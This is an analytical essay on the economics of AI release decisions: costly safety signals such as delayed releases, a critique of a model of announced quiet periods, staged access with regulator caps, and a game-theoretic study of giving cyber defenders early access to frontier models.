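The model assumes that a strong firm never quits, which may be false for AI. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, saw Anthropic's 2026 revision of its pause commitment as dropping a "veneer of safety". Her conclusion would follow if careful developers always kept such promises. But Anthropic argued that pausing on its own could leave the frontier to less careful rivals, and a careful developer could believe that.

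### Costly signals and the first Claude

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it fails to follow through. It distinguishes four types.

| Type of signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | A promise to test models |
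| Sunk costs | From the start | Building test facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future, rather than now | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At first, but it may recover the money later | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

In the running example, a promise to pause lets outsiders tell the two developers apart only if the penalty for breaking it is more than 6. Otherwise the careless developer could promise to wait, collect the reward and release anyway.

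The report's main example of a costly signal is Anthropic's decision to delay the release of its chatbot, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company trained the first version in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public models was smaller. Imbrie and colleagues classify the lost revenue as an installment cost and argue that the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible by showing that the company would not join the rush that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT.

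The separating condition may well have held, because a developer that values safety research loses less by holding a model back for that research than one that values only sales. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue it gave up, and a young company without an established product may have had less to lose than a larger one. The stated reason for the delay also concerned the pace of AI progress, so the delay is weak evidence about how Anthropic would treat a model it thought was dangerous in itself.

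### Is "too dangerous to release" just marketing?

Critics argue that a developer who calls a model too dangerous to release is advertising how powerful the model is. The suspicion is not new. According to TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release in February 2019, then released it in stages over the rest of the year.

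In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but offered the model only to selected partners (DGI, *The Deferral Trap*). It released a model of the same class to the public on June 9 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Marcus points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the warning, and that two months later the company added some guardrails and put the model on sale.

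Publicity of this kind can make a pause less informative even when the developer is sincere. In the running example, it raises the reward for pausing equally for careful and careless developers. Once it is worth more than 2, some careless developers also pause. If half of all developers are careless and the publicity is worth 5, all the careless ones pause, and outsiders learn nothing from a pause.

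The events that Marcus lists fit both explanations, because a developer that wanted attention could restrict a model, add safeguards and then release it, just as a cautious developer would with a dangerous model. To tell the two explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how much revenue the developer gave up, after subtracting what it gained from partners, internal use and a higher valuation. They should also check whether the restriction lasts after the attention fades, because most of the publicity comes at the start while lost sales keep adding up.

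Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* raises the cynics' question of why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, but finds the company's actions understandable and explains them in economic terms. If anything, strong economic reasons to release suggest that the earlier restriction was expensive; they do not show that it was insincere.

Outside tests can show whether the danger a company warned about was real. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that cybersecurity experts agreed the model's capabilities mattered, though some doubted the most alarming claims. Their agreement is evidence that the warning was not a pure bluff, but a company can also use a true warning as marketing.

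A developer would give better evidence of its motive by setting its release conditions in advance. If it publishes the test results or safeguards it will require before a release, outsiders can check whether it kept to those conditions or released when the market suited it. Without published conditions, a release after two months is hard to interpret.

Publicity is a much less plausible motive for the 2022 delay, because Anthropic described it in *Core Views* only after it had begun to deploy Claude. But a delay is also a poor signal while few people know about it.

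### Questions to ask about a delay

Outsiders can interpret a delay only if they know that a model exists and roughly when to expect it. After OpenAI paused work in August 2026, Heath offered three explanations for Anthropic's silence about similar problems. Anthropic's alignment work might have been ahead of OpenAI's, its internal models might have been less capable, or it might have seen warning signs it had not discussed. If a developer announces a quiet period in advance, outsiders can at least distinguish it from ordinary inactivity.

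The relevant cost of an early or late release is the company's net loss, after any benefit from internal use, publicity or reassigned computers. Outsiders can easily misjudge this loss because, as CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes, companies may count costs differently from governments. Published figures also need careful reading. OpenAI said in August that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, but those models accounted for only part of its internal use.

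A delay is weak evidence of care if the developer has little to lose by waiting, either because its model is late or because it lacks enough computers to serve customers. The timing of a delay can also hide its cause. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models managers who keep failing projects alive to protect their reputations. When a public shock forces a few projects to close whatever the manager's ability, many other managers close theirs at the same time, even if the shock did not affect them. Similarly, a developer with an ordinary technical problem could postpone its model just after a safety scare and blame the scare.

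**Could the developer quietly abandon the pause?** A developer that can end its pause on any day has committed to very little. In the running example, the careless developer loses only about 0.6 from one week of a quarter's pause. Starkov (2020), in *Only Time Will Tell*, studies senders who cannot commit to future costly actions, so no single action is enough to separate the types. The published version shows that separation must then come through attrition, as the weakest type gradually gives up and reveals itself. Outsiders should therefore give little credit for the first week of an open-ended pause and more as it continues, provided they would notice if it ended.

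## Announcing a pause: the patch and pivot model

In *Real Option AI*, Buhai models a firm that decides when to make small or large changes to its technology and how often to publish test results. A pause is a period in which the firm publishes nothing. Buhai assumes that outsiders can always see when a pause begins and ends, which they must be able to do to judge it.

That is different from delaying a release, and a developer can do either without the other. For example, DGI describes how Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but still published its system card.

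Buhai concludes that short, announced silences help the firm without harming its customers, and that regulators should allow them. The model is useful for thinking about announced pauses, but several steps of the argument fail, including the one meant to show that silence is valuable to the firm.

### What the firm knows and what it publishes

A single number, *z*, describes the state of the firm's technology, and only the firm can see it. It changes continuously and partly at random:

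d*z* = μ(*z*) d*t* + φ(*z*) d*W*

Here μ is the drift, φ the volatility and d*W* a random shock. The firm is one of two types, but Buhai assumes the technology changes in the same way for both, so outsiders only have to estimate *z*.

The firm publishes results at random times, each equal to *z* plus a random error. It chooses the publication rate λ, the average number of results per unit of time. A higher rate costs more, and a rate of zero costs nothing. Outsiders always know the current rate, so they can distinguish a firm that has stopped publishing from one that happens to have no new result.

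The results cover both performance and safety, but *z* is a single number, so the model can't represent an AI system that becomes more useful and more dangerous at the same time, for example by getting better at finding software flaws.

### Patches and pivots

The firm can pay to change *z* immediately. A patch, such as fine-tuning or reducing response time, costs *K*₁. A pivot, such as a new base model, costs more, *K*₂. When *z* falls to a trigger β₁, the firm patches and *z* jumps to a target *z*₁. When *z* rises to a higher trigger β₂, the firm pivots and *z* jumps to a target *z*₂. It waits while *z* is between the triggers. Buhai calls this pattern a release ladder and uses it to explain why AI companies seem to alternate between quiet periods, series of small updates and occasional major changes.

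Let *V*(*z*) be the value of the firm, π its profit per unit of time and *r* the discount rate. Between the triggers,

*rV* = π + μ*V*′ + ½φ²*V*″ − publication cost

The left side is the return the firm requires on its value. The right side is the firm's profit after the cost of publishing, plus the expected change in its value. Value matching and smooth pasting apply at the triggers, as in McDonald and Siegel's model, and a further condition applies to the targets.

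| Condition | Patch | Pivot | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value matching | *V*(β₁) = *V*(*z*₁) − *K*₁ | *V*(β₂) = *V*(*z*₂) − *K*₂ | At the trigger, waiting is worth as much as paying for the change |
| Smooth pasting | *V*′(β₁) = 0 | *V*′(β₂) = 0 | The payoff from a change is the same whatever state the firm leaves, so the value of waiting must also be flat at the trigger |
| Best target | *V*′(*z*₁) = 0 | *V*′(*z*₂) = 0 | After paying, the firm can't gain by choosing a slightly different target |

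The pivot moves *z* downwards, because the four points are in the order β₁, *z*₁, *z*₂, β₂. This is odd if *z* measures quality, because buyers want high quality. A new architecture may well start out less polished than a mature one, but it should then improve faster. In this model, *z* changes in the same way after a pivot as before, so the firm would pay for a pivot only if a very high *z* reduced its profit.

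### Why beliefs stop jumping

Outsiders have an estimate *m* of the state and a variance *v* that measures their uncertainty. When the firm publishes a result *y* whose error has variance *s*, they take a weighted average:

new *m* = (*m*/*v* + *y*/*s*) / (1/*v* + 1/*s*)

If the estimate is 8 and both variances are 1, a result of 6 lowers the estimate to 7. Outsiders cannot predict the direction of these jumps, because the estimate already reflects everything they know.

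Between results, outsiders learn nothing new, so their estimate follows a smooth path that they can calculate in advance from the technology's usual drift. The estimate jumps only when the firm publishes, so it does not jump while λ is zero. Outsiders can see that the firm has stopped publishing, so the lack of results does not surprise them either. The belief therefore loses its martingale part, the component that moves unpredictably and averages zero.

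The technology keeps changing during the silence, so outsiders usually become less certain about it as the last result gets older, and they give more weight to the next one. If their uncertainty *v* has risen from 1 to 4, a result of 6 lowers their estimate from 8 to 6.4, rather than to 7, as it would have if *v* had stayed at 1. Silence therefore postpones jumps in belief and can make the next one larger.

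### When a buyer adopts

A buyer adopts the product once public belief reaches a cutoff α. Adoption at belief *m* is worth *am* − *p*, where *a* is the value of each unit of quality and *p* is the price. Buhai assumes the firm also stops publishing when belief is close to the cutoff. Belief then drifts towards a long-run level *M* at speed κ(*M* − *m*).

By waiting a little longer, the buyer gets a better product, which adds *a*κ(*M* − *m*) per unit of time. The delay costs *r* times the value of adopting now. The two are equal at the cutoff:

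*a*κ(*M* − α) = *r*(*a*α − *p*)

Solving for α gives

α = (κ*M* + (*r*/*a*)*p*) / (κ + *r*)

If κ = 1, *M* = 10, *a* = 1, *p* = 4 and *r* = 0.1, the cutoff is 10.4/1.1, or about 9.45. The buyer would break even by adopting at a belief of 4 but waits until belief reaches the cutoff. At a belief of 7, adopting immediately is worth 3, while waiting about 1.7 units of time to reach the cutoff is worth 4.6 after discounting.

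The cutoff rises by only 0.09 when the price rises by 1, but by 0.91 when the long-run belief rises by 1. If improvement is slow (κ = 0.1), the cutoff falls to 7 because the better product is no longer worth such a long wait.

The buyer in this formula is waiting for a better product and expects no new information. The formula fits products whose quality is fixed at purchase, such as a copy of downloadable weights. Subscribers to a hosted model get later improvements anyway, so they should subscribe as soon as the service is worth its price.

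If the firm kept publishing near the cutoff, the buyer might also wait for the next result, and the value of waiting would depend on *v*. The silence removes this complication and leaves a single cutoff. Buhai argues that the firm would choose to stay silent because belief is about to reach the cutoff anyway. Another good result would gain the firm little, while a bad one could delay the sale.

Buhai's main theorem also places the cutoff above the pivot trigger. But if outsiders knew that the firm always pivoted when *z* reached 9, they could never believe that *z* was 9.45, so nobody would adopt. Buhai avoids this problem by assuming that outsiders are slightly unsure where the triggers are, which allows a cutoff slightly above the pivot trigger, but no higher.

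### Borrowing and the cost of a takeover

Debt can distort the timing of a costly change, because shareholders pay for the change and creditors receive part of the benefit. Manso (2007), in *Investment Reversibility and Agency Cost of Debt*, showed that the resulting loss in firm value is limited when a firm can switch between technologies at a cost. Until they default, shareholders maximise the firm's cash flow after interest, so the present value of cash flow up to default is at least as high as it would be under the best policy for the firm. After a default, creditors own the firm and can switch to the technology that policy would be using. The loss is therefore at most the present value of the highest switching cost.

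Buhai applies this limit to patches and pivots. If *T* is the time until default and *C* is the most a new owner would have to spend to put the technology back on the best path,

loss from debt ≤ expected value of *C*e^(−*rT*)

If *C* is 20, the discount rate is 10% and the firm is certain to default in five years, the loss is at most about 12. In the extreme case, shareholders default just before an expensive pivot and leave creditors to pay for it. Buhai concludes that if a new owner can make patches at no extra cost, borrowing doesn't affect when patches are made, and any distortion is limited to pivots.

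In the appendix, Buhai derives a weaker limit than in the main text. It adds a second loss, from bad decisions that shareholders make before default, which is zero only if they follow the best policy until then. Manso does not need this term because each technology's cash flow in that model develops independently of the firm's past choices. Manso warns that the limit does not apply when one project changes the later cash flows of others, as patches and pivots do because both move the same *z*.

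The result for patches is also narrow, because Buhai considers only periods in which the firm patches without ever pivoting or defaulting, so that its debt carries no risk. But *z* moves at random between the triggers, so a firm that keeps patching will eventually reach the pivot trigger. If it could default after that, its shareholders would already take this into account when timing patches. If it could never default, borrowing would not distort pivots either. The result is therefore best read as an approximation for a firm that is very unlikely to default.

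### Would the firm ever pivot?

A patch and a pivot each have a fixed cost, however far they move the technology, and the firm can choose any target state with either. It should therefore choose the most valuable state in both cases. Suppose that state is worth 20, a patch costs 1 and a pivot costs 5. The firm is left with 19 after a patch and 15 after a pivot, so it would never pivot.

Buhai's conditions lead to the same contradiction. The firm must prefer the patch at the lower trigger and the pivot at the upper one, which is possible only if both are worth the same after costs. The pivot's target must then be worth *K*₂ − *K*₁ more than the patch's, which is 4 in this example. But a firm that can patch to any state could patch to the pivot's target and gain that 4.

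The model therefore needs a limit on how far a patch can take the technology. Such a limit is realistic, because no amount of fine-tuning turns a small model into a much larger one. But it would change the solution, because a patch might then go all the way to the limit, where the firm's value is still rising and *V*′(*z*₁) is not zero. Buhai's proof that the triggers and targets exist and are unique does not cover this case.

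In the appendix, Buhai also uses a simplified example, in which profit, drift and volatility are constant, to show that a higher fee makes the firm wait longer and then make a larger change. That is plausible, and standard in other models with fixed costs, but this example can't establish it, because a firm with the same profit in every state would never pay for a change. The firm's value in the example is a constant plus two exponential terms, so its slope can be zero at one point at most. The ladder requires it to be zero at four points, the two triggers and the two targets.

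### What silence adds

Buhai's main claim is that announced silence makes the firm act decisively. Without it, a firm near a trigger might use a mixed strategy, sometimes patching and sometimes waiting in the same state. Buhai argues that this wastes value and that a short silence around each trigger rules it out.

A firm randomises only if it is indifferent between its choices. Its gain from patching in state *z* is

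*G*(*z*) = *V*(*z*₁) − *K*₁ − *V*(*z*)

This gain is zero at the trigger. Buhai assumes that *V* is curved there, so *G* cannot stay at zero over an interval, and the firm would never randomise over an interval of states. For example, if *G* is −2(*z* − β₁)², a firm that patches when *z* is 0.1 above the trigger loses 0.02 compared with waiting. In the appendix, Buhai notes that this part of the proof does not use silence.

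The firm is indifferent only at the trigger itself. Buhai uses silence to show that public belief cannot stay at such a point. But the firm bases its decision on *z*, which cannot stay at the trigger because the firm resets it as soon as it gets there. Silence therefore adds nothing to the argument that the firm will patch or pivot at a definite point. Its role in the model is on the buyer's side, where it produces a single adoption cutoff.

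### What outsiders learn from the silence itself

A firm that stops publishing only near a trigger reveals that a change is close. Suppose the patch trigger is 0, and outsiders think *z* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, so their estimate is 5. The firm has announced that it will stop publishing whenever *z* is below 0.5. As soon as it stops, their estimate drops from 5 to 0.25, and it doesn't jump again during the silence.

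Buhai replies that this effect shrinks as the window narrows and disappears in the limit. If the firm stops publishing only when *z* is below 0.05, outsiders see a silence a tenth as often, and its average effect on their estimate falls from about 0.24 to 0.025. However, the effect shrinks only on average. A narrower window makes each silence more informative, so when one occurs, the estimate falls to 0.025, slightly further than before.

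If the firm also stopped publishing when *z* was within the same distance of a pivot trigger at 10, the estimate would stay at 5 during a silence. Outsiders would still know that *z* was close to either 0 or 10 and that the firm was about to patch or pivot.

Buhai also describes a version in which the firm stops publishing when the public estimate, rather than *z*, enters a certain range. Outsiders can predict this silence, so they learn nothing from it. But the estimate may be far from *z*, so the silence need not come just before a patch or a pivot.

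Fixed dates have the same advantage and the same drawback. The European Central Bank (ECB) explains in *What is the quiet period* that it restricts what its policymakers say before scheduled meetings to prevent excessive volatility and needless speculation. Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2009) confirmed in *Purdah* that financial markets are substantially more sensitive to statements from the US Federal Reserve around its meetings. Everyone knows the dates of these meetings, so the silence itself reveals nothing. An AI developer could similarly announce a quiet fortnight before a scheduled release, but it could not announce when *z* will reach a trigger, because it doesn't know that in advance.

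A developer therefore has to choose between silence that reveals nothing and silence that begins when its technology reaches a critical point. Buhai's proofs require the developer to be silent around the triggers and outsiders to learn nothing from that silence.

### Rivals and unannounced gaps

The model has only one firm, and Buhai leaves rivals for later work. With a rival, a firm's silence could hurt it by revealing its plans. In the running example, waiting a quarter for the perfect test is worth 72 − 43.2*q*, where *q* is the probability that a rival releases first, and releasing today is worth 50. If *q* is 0.4 when the firm waits in secret, waiting is worth about 55. Suppose instead that the rival notices the silence, guesses that a major release is coming and hurries, which raises *q* to 0.6. Waiting is then worth only about 46, less than releasing today.

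Buhai also leaves for later the case where outsiders have to guess the publication rate. A developer that publishes a result every two weeks on average, at random times, will publish nothing in about 14% of four-week periods even if it never pauses. Without an announcement, outsiders can't tell such a gap from a deliberate silence.

In the model, on the other hand, outsiders can't see patches and pivots and learn about them only from later results. That may be true of a small change to a hosted model, but most companies announce a new base model. If outsiders know the firm's targets and see it pivot, they know that *z* is now exactly at the pivot's target, *z*₂, so their estimate jumps to that value whether or not the firm publishes any results.

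Finally, outsiders in the model learn only from the firm, while real customers can also look at independent tests. *When Public Signals Backfire* reports a laboratory experiment in which senders disclosed less when a public signal related to their private information was more favourable. Receivers who saw no disclosure moved their guesses towards the signal, and could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. Staying silent about a bad internal result might therefore hurt a developer with a good outside test score less than the model implies.

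### Quiet periods as policy

Buhai proposes a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies that meet its conditions. Quiet periods would have to be short, announced in advance and staggered across companies, and each company's total quiet time would be capped. Regulators would control how often a company publishes but not the content. Buhai argues that the company gains because it stops randomising, while the cap keeps any loss to buyers very small.

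That gain disappears if the firm would not have randomised anyway. A company may have other reasons for a quiet period, such as finishing its tests before anyone quotes partial results, but the model omits them, so it cannot be used to show that they outweigh the disadvantages.

The conditions still make sense as limits on a practice companies might adopt on their own. Announcements let outsiders tell a pause from an ordinary gap. Staggering keeps some news coming, and Buhai warns that welfare would fall if the whole industry went silent at once. But staggering makes it even harder to time a silence to a trigger, because two companies may reach their triggers in the same week and only one can go quiet.

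A company could also satisfy a rule about how often it must publish by publishing trivial results. This can't happen in the model because every publication is an unbiased measurement of *z* and the firm cannot select the flattering ones.

Someone also has to enforce the silence, because a developer with an unusually good result has a reason to break its own quiet period. Once outsiders expect this, they will interpret continued silence as bad news. Even members of the ECB's Governing Council sometimes breach their quiet period. Gnan and Rieder (2021), in *The (not so) quiet period in the run-up to monetary policy meetings*, study why and when they do so, and call the quiet period a double-edged sword.

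### Certifying that a company can roll back

The second proposal is to certify how easily a company can undo a change. A certifier would check how long a rollback takes, whether the company can replace one component without disturbing others, and whether its records allow an audit. Buhai rightly adds that a label is useful only if it depends on tests like these.

In the model, easier rollback benefits creditors, who spend less if they take over. Buhai also expects it to bring the timing of pivots closer to the ideal, but the equations do not support this. Shareholders receive nothing after a default, so creditors' later costs don't affect when shareholders pivot. Easier rollback could affect the timing indirectly if lenders charged a certified company less interest, but the model treats interest payments as fixed.

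Buhai also suggests loan terms that give a certified company more time to pivot before creditors force it to default, but in the model only shareholders decide when to default. Buhai's claim that buyers benefit is doubtful too, because it assumes that an earlier pivot brings adoption forward. A pivot lowers *z*, so later results should lower public belief and delay adoption.

Limiting the damage from a harmful release is a much better reason to certify rollback. If a harmful model causes damage of 5 a week, as in the running example, withdrawing it a week sooner prevents damage of 5. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours because it had one ready. A certificate for this purpose should measure how quickly a company can withdraw a model from its users, which may have little to do with how much a new owner would have to spend. It would be of little use for downloadable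 weights, because the company can't recall the copies.

### Safety news during a quiet period

Buhai defines welfare as the firm's value plus its buyers' surplus. This leaves out everyone else a model can harm, such as the patients of a hospital that attackers break into. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares immediate release with withholding a model or releasing it in stages, and includes the expected harm from attackers in that comparison.

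Buyers too can lose more than Buhai's calculation suggests. Suppose a buyer is about to adopt at a belief of 9.45, and the true state is 10.4 with probability 0.9 and 0.9 with probability 0.1. At a price of 4, adopting is worth 5.45 on average. If an accurate result arrived before the buyer adopted, the buyer would adopt only in the good state, and the average payoff would rise to 5.76. Silence therefore reduces this buyer's payoff by about 0.31 on average, and by 3.1 if the state is bad. Buhai's argument that the firm prefers silence near the cutoff depends on this same possibility that bad news would delay the sale.

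For other people, the main harm comes from a late warning. In the running example, a harmful model causes a total loss of 30 if the developer notices the harm after three weeks and withdraws the model a week later. Suppose instead that users have the weights and will stop using the model only when the developer warns them. If a four-week quiet period delays the warning by four weeks, the loss rises from 30 to 50. That is above 40, the loss at which the developer should have spent a quarter on the perfect test before release.

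A cap on the total length of quiet periods gives less protection than it seems to. If companies could be silent for 5% of the year and faults appeared at random, only 5% of faults would appear during a silence. But Buhai places one silence around the patch trigger, where performance is at its worst or misalignment at its highest, and another just before buyers adopt. A company could therefore stay within the cap and still withhold a large share of the news that people most need.

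Evidence from ordinary software suggests that disclosure also speeds up repairs. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to fix a vulnerability, and that instant disclosure brought the fix forward by almost 29 days. If AI companies respond to publicity in the same way, a quiet period could delay the repair as well as the warning.

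But some details are better withheld for a while. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports an analysis of 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. The analysis found that publishing exploit code (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) before a fix existed did not make companies act more urgently and gave criminals a head start. The two findings are compatible, because a developer can warn people about a flaw without publishing the code to exploit it.

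Any safe harbour should therefore exclude serious safety faults. A developer could stop publishing benchmark scores for two weeks but would still have to report a dangerous failure at once, leaving out details that would help attackers. Beliefs could then jump during a quiet period, which Buhai's model rules out. This is a minor drawback, because the firm doesn't need the silence to decide when to patch or pivot.

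## Planning a release in stages

So far, the developer in the running example could release its model only to everyone or to nobody. It could also widen access in stages, deciding at each stage whether to continue, hold or withdraw. Suppose it gives the model to a tenth of its users for three months, then either opens it to everyone or withdraws it.

If the model is safe, releasing it to the first tenth of users is worth 10 straight away. Releasing it to the other nine tenths would be worth 90, but the delay reduces this to 81, so the total is 91. If the model is harmful, the first stage does a tenth of the damage, which is 15. If the first stage always reveals harm, the plan is worth 0.8 × 91 − 0.2 × 15 = 69.8.

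A quarter of real use may not reveal harm. If the stage reveals it in 60% of harmful cases, the developer widens access in the other 40% and loses a total of 15 + 0.9 × 135 = 136.5 in each. The plan is then worth about 60.1.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release to everyone today | 50 |
| Wait a quarter for the imperfect test | 56.7 |
| Release to a tenth of users, with harm revealed 60% of the time | 60.1 |
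| Release to a tenth of users, with harm always revealed | 69.8 |
| Wait a quarter for the perfect test | 72 |

The stage is better than releasing today if it reveals harm at least 19% of the time, and better than the imperfect test if it does so at least 47% of the time. Both thresholds assume that the stage raises no false alarms. If it also led the developer to withdraw 10% of safe models, its value would fall from 60.1 to 53.6, which is less than the value of the imperfect test.

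### Who comes first, what to measure and when to stop

A developer can use a first stage to learn how people use and misuse the model, or to give some people time to prepare for its wider release. These two purposes call for different first users.

The developer can learn about misuse only if the first users resemble the later ones. If it picks trusted partners who would never misuse the model, a harmful model does no damage in the first stage, but the developer learns nothing about the harm and then widens access. This plan is worth 0.8 × 91 − 0.2 × 121.5 = 48.5, slightly less than releasing to everyone today.

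A stage with trusted partners can still be worthwhile if they use the time to reduce the later damage, for example by repairing software that attackers would otherwise break into. In the running example, they would have to reduce that damage by about 6% for the stage to be better than releasing today, and by about 34% for it to be better than the imperfect test.

The number of users in the first stage limits which failures the developer can detect. If one user in 10,000 would trigger a failure, a stage with 10,000 users has a 63% chance of producing it at least once, and a stage with 30,000 users has a 95% chance. The developer still has to notice the failure, so the schedule should name who reads the logs and complaints. It should also list the harms that would take longer than the stage to appear.

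The schedule should also state in advance what would stop the next step, because by the end of the first stage customers are waiting and a doubtful result is easy to explain away. In the running example, the developer should widen access only if the probability that the model is safe exceeds 60%. A quarter without visible harm raises that probability from 80% to 91% if the stage had a 60% chance of revealing harm from an unsafe model, but leaves it at 80% if the stage could not have revealed the harm.

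### A cap on users instead of a tax

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study who should decide the size of the first stage. In their model, a developer sells an AI system over two periods, and each user may impose harm of unknown size on everyone else. Releasing the system to *m* people in the first period reveals information about the harm with probability (*m*/*κ*)^*α*, where *κ* is the number of users at which learning is certain. Because *α* is between 0 and 1, each additional user raises this probability by less than the one before.

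If the expected benefit of the system exceeds the expected harm, society should release it to everyone at once and withdraw it later if necessary. Otherwise the best number of first users is

*m* = *κ* × (*αΛN*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*))

up to a maximum of *κ*. *N* is the population. *Λ* is the expected future gain per person from having the information, divided by the expected net loss from one more early user, with each period weighted by its importance. For example, if *α* is one half and *κ* is a quarter of the population, the best share of first users is simply *Λ*². A planner with a *Λ* of 0.3 would start with 9% of the population. A developer that worries less about the harm might have a *Λ* of 0.5 and start with 25%. A developer that bears none of the harm would skip the stage and sell to everyone who will pay.

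Economists usually recommend correcting such a gap with a tax or with liability equal to the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues show that liability works if the developer and society agree about the risk. If society expects harm of 100 but the developer expects 40, the developer plans on paying 40 and releases too widely. The regulator could instead charge for the expected harm in advance, but the correct charge depends on what the developer believes. An optimistic developer should pay more, so it has a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

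The proposed solution is for the regulator to cap the number of first users and, once the results are in, either approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. This works whatever the developer believes about the risk. It also works when the developer can pay for harm only up to the amount of its revenue, whereas liability fails under that limit even when everyone agrees about the risk.

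The result depends on measuring welfare by the regulator's beliefs, and the model assumes that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator. If the developer's optimism is justified, the cap delays a useful product without any benefit. The model also assumes that the results of the first stage are public, whereas a real developer might be the only one to see them.

Releasing a model in stages can be valuable even when the damage is irreversible. In the running example, the damage from the first tenth of users is permanent, but the developer can still spare the other nine tenths. Staging loses its value only if the first users can pass the model on to everyone else, as they can with downloadable weights. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat an irreversible release as a case in which the second period does not count, so the regulator simply permits or forbids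 it.

The paper's example of a voluntary first stage is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partner programme for Claude Mythos Preview. The example fits only partly, because Anthropic chose partners it trusted, and their use could reveal little about what attackers would do. The programme's main stated purpose was to let the partners repair their software.

### Giving defenders a head start

Software companies faced a similar timing problem long before AI. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can publish it at once, which alerts attackers before a patch exists, or keep it secret, which gives the company little reason to hurry. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model a planner who sets a deadline for publication and a company that then decides when to release its patch. The company usually takes longer than is best for society, so the planner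 shortens the deadline. The best deadline lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy. In practice, 90 days has become the usual deadline. They also find that a longer deadline does not always produce a better patch.

The deadline protects users only if attackers do not find the flaw in the meantime. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI is removing this protection, because attackers can use the same models to find flaws cheaply. They therefore apply the idea of a deadline to the AI model itself. The developer gives the model to selected defenders first and to everyone else after a defensive window, during which likely attackers cannot use it.

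The game has four steps.

1. The developer commits to a window of between 0 and 48 weeks, or withholds the new model from both sides.
2. The defender receives the new model at once. The attacker has to use the previous one until the window ends.
3. Each week, the defender and the attacker each try one action on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model used.
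4. Once the attacker has a working exploit, it can do damage every week. A fully exposed flaw costs 1 a week, and the cost falls as users install the patch, which takes nine weeks to reach everyone.

Because the two sides' interests are exactly opposed and each can see the other's progress, solving the game backwards from the last week gives the best play for both. The developer then picks the window with the highest value for the defender, after subtracting 0.05 for each week it withholds the model from the attacker.

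The probabilities in step 3 drive the result. The average time to complete a series of steps is the sum of 1/*p* over the steps, where *p* is the weekly chance of success. For a single flaw, and leaving out attacks that start from a patch, the paper's estimates imply these averages:

| AI model used | Defender's weeks to ship a patch | Attacker's weeks to a working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Both use GPT-4o | 34.7 | 39.3 |
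| Both use o4-mini | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| Both use Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| Both use Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Both use Claude Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Defender uses Mythos Preview, attacker Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

Giving both sides Mythos Preview instead of Opus 4.6 saves the defender 3 weeks and the attacker 4.6 weeks. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the average patch arrives about a week and a half before the average exploit.

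In the full game with two flaws, the defender's welfare is −13.22 if both sides get Mythos Preview immediately and −9.47 if the attacker has to use Opus 4.6 throughout. Giving both sides a better model hardly helps the defender, whose welfare is −13.79 when both use GPT-4o, and attacks become more frequent as the shared model improves. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, in which both sides improve but neither gains an advantage.

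When there are two flaws, the best window for keeping the attacker out is 24 weeks. It improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with public release, and subtracting the loss of 1.2 from delay leaves a net gain of 2.28. Extending the window to all 48 weeks would raise the improvement only to 3.75, because most of the benefit comes in the first half. The loss from delay would double to 2.4, reducing the net gain to 1.35.

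### How much the 24 weeks can bear

In Landolt and colleagues' estimates, both sides are equally likely to find a flaw in a given week. With the two oldest models, the defender finishes first on average despite having more steps, because writing and testing a patch are each much more likely to succeed than writing an exploit. The attacker takes the lead only with Opus 4.5, because the estimates for writing exploits rise faster than those for finding or patching flaws. The defender's longer list of steps, to which Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's lead, therefore does not fully explain it. The case for a window depends on how good a model is at writing exploits compared with finding and patching flaws.

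GPT-5.1 estimated the weekly probabilities for these abilities from benchmark results and system cards, playing a panel of five experts with different professional roles, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer. To allow for error, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 sets of values for each of four successive releases, based on how much the panel members disagreed. Early access for defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws. But five roles played by one model may share the same mistakes, so their disagreement probably understates the uncertainty.

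Landolt and colleagues could not find the cost of delay in public data, so instead of estimating it they tried a range of values and chose 0.05 because an intermediate window is best at that value. They report that some window remains best across the range they examined for Mythos Preview, but its length changes. The 24 weeks should therefore not serve as a recommendation for a real release.

The best window also depends on the number of flaws, at 12 weeks for one flaw and 24 for two. The calculation becomes too large beyond three flaws, while real defenders face thousands at once. More flaws could justify a longer window, but two data points are too few to estimate how much longer.

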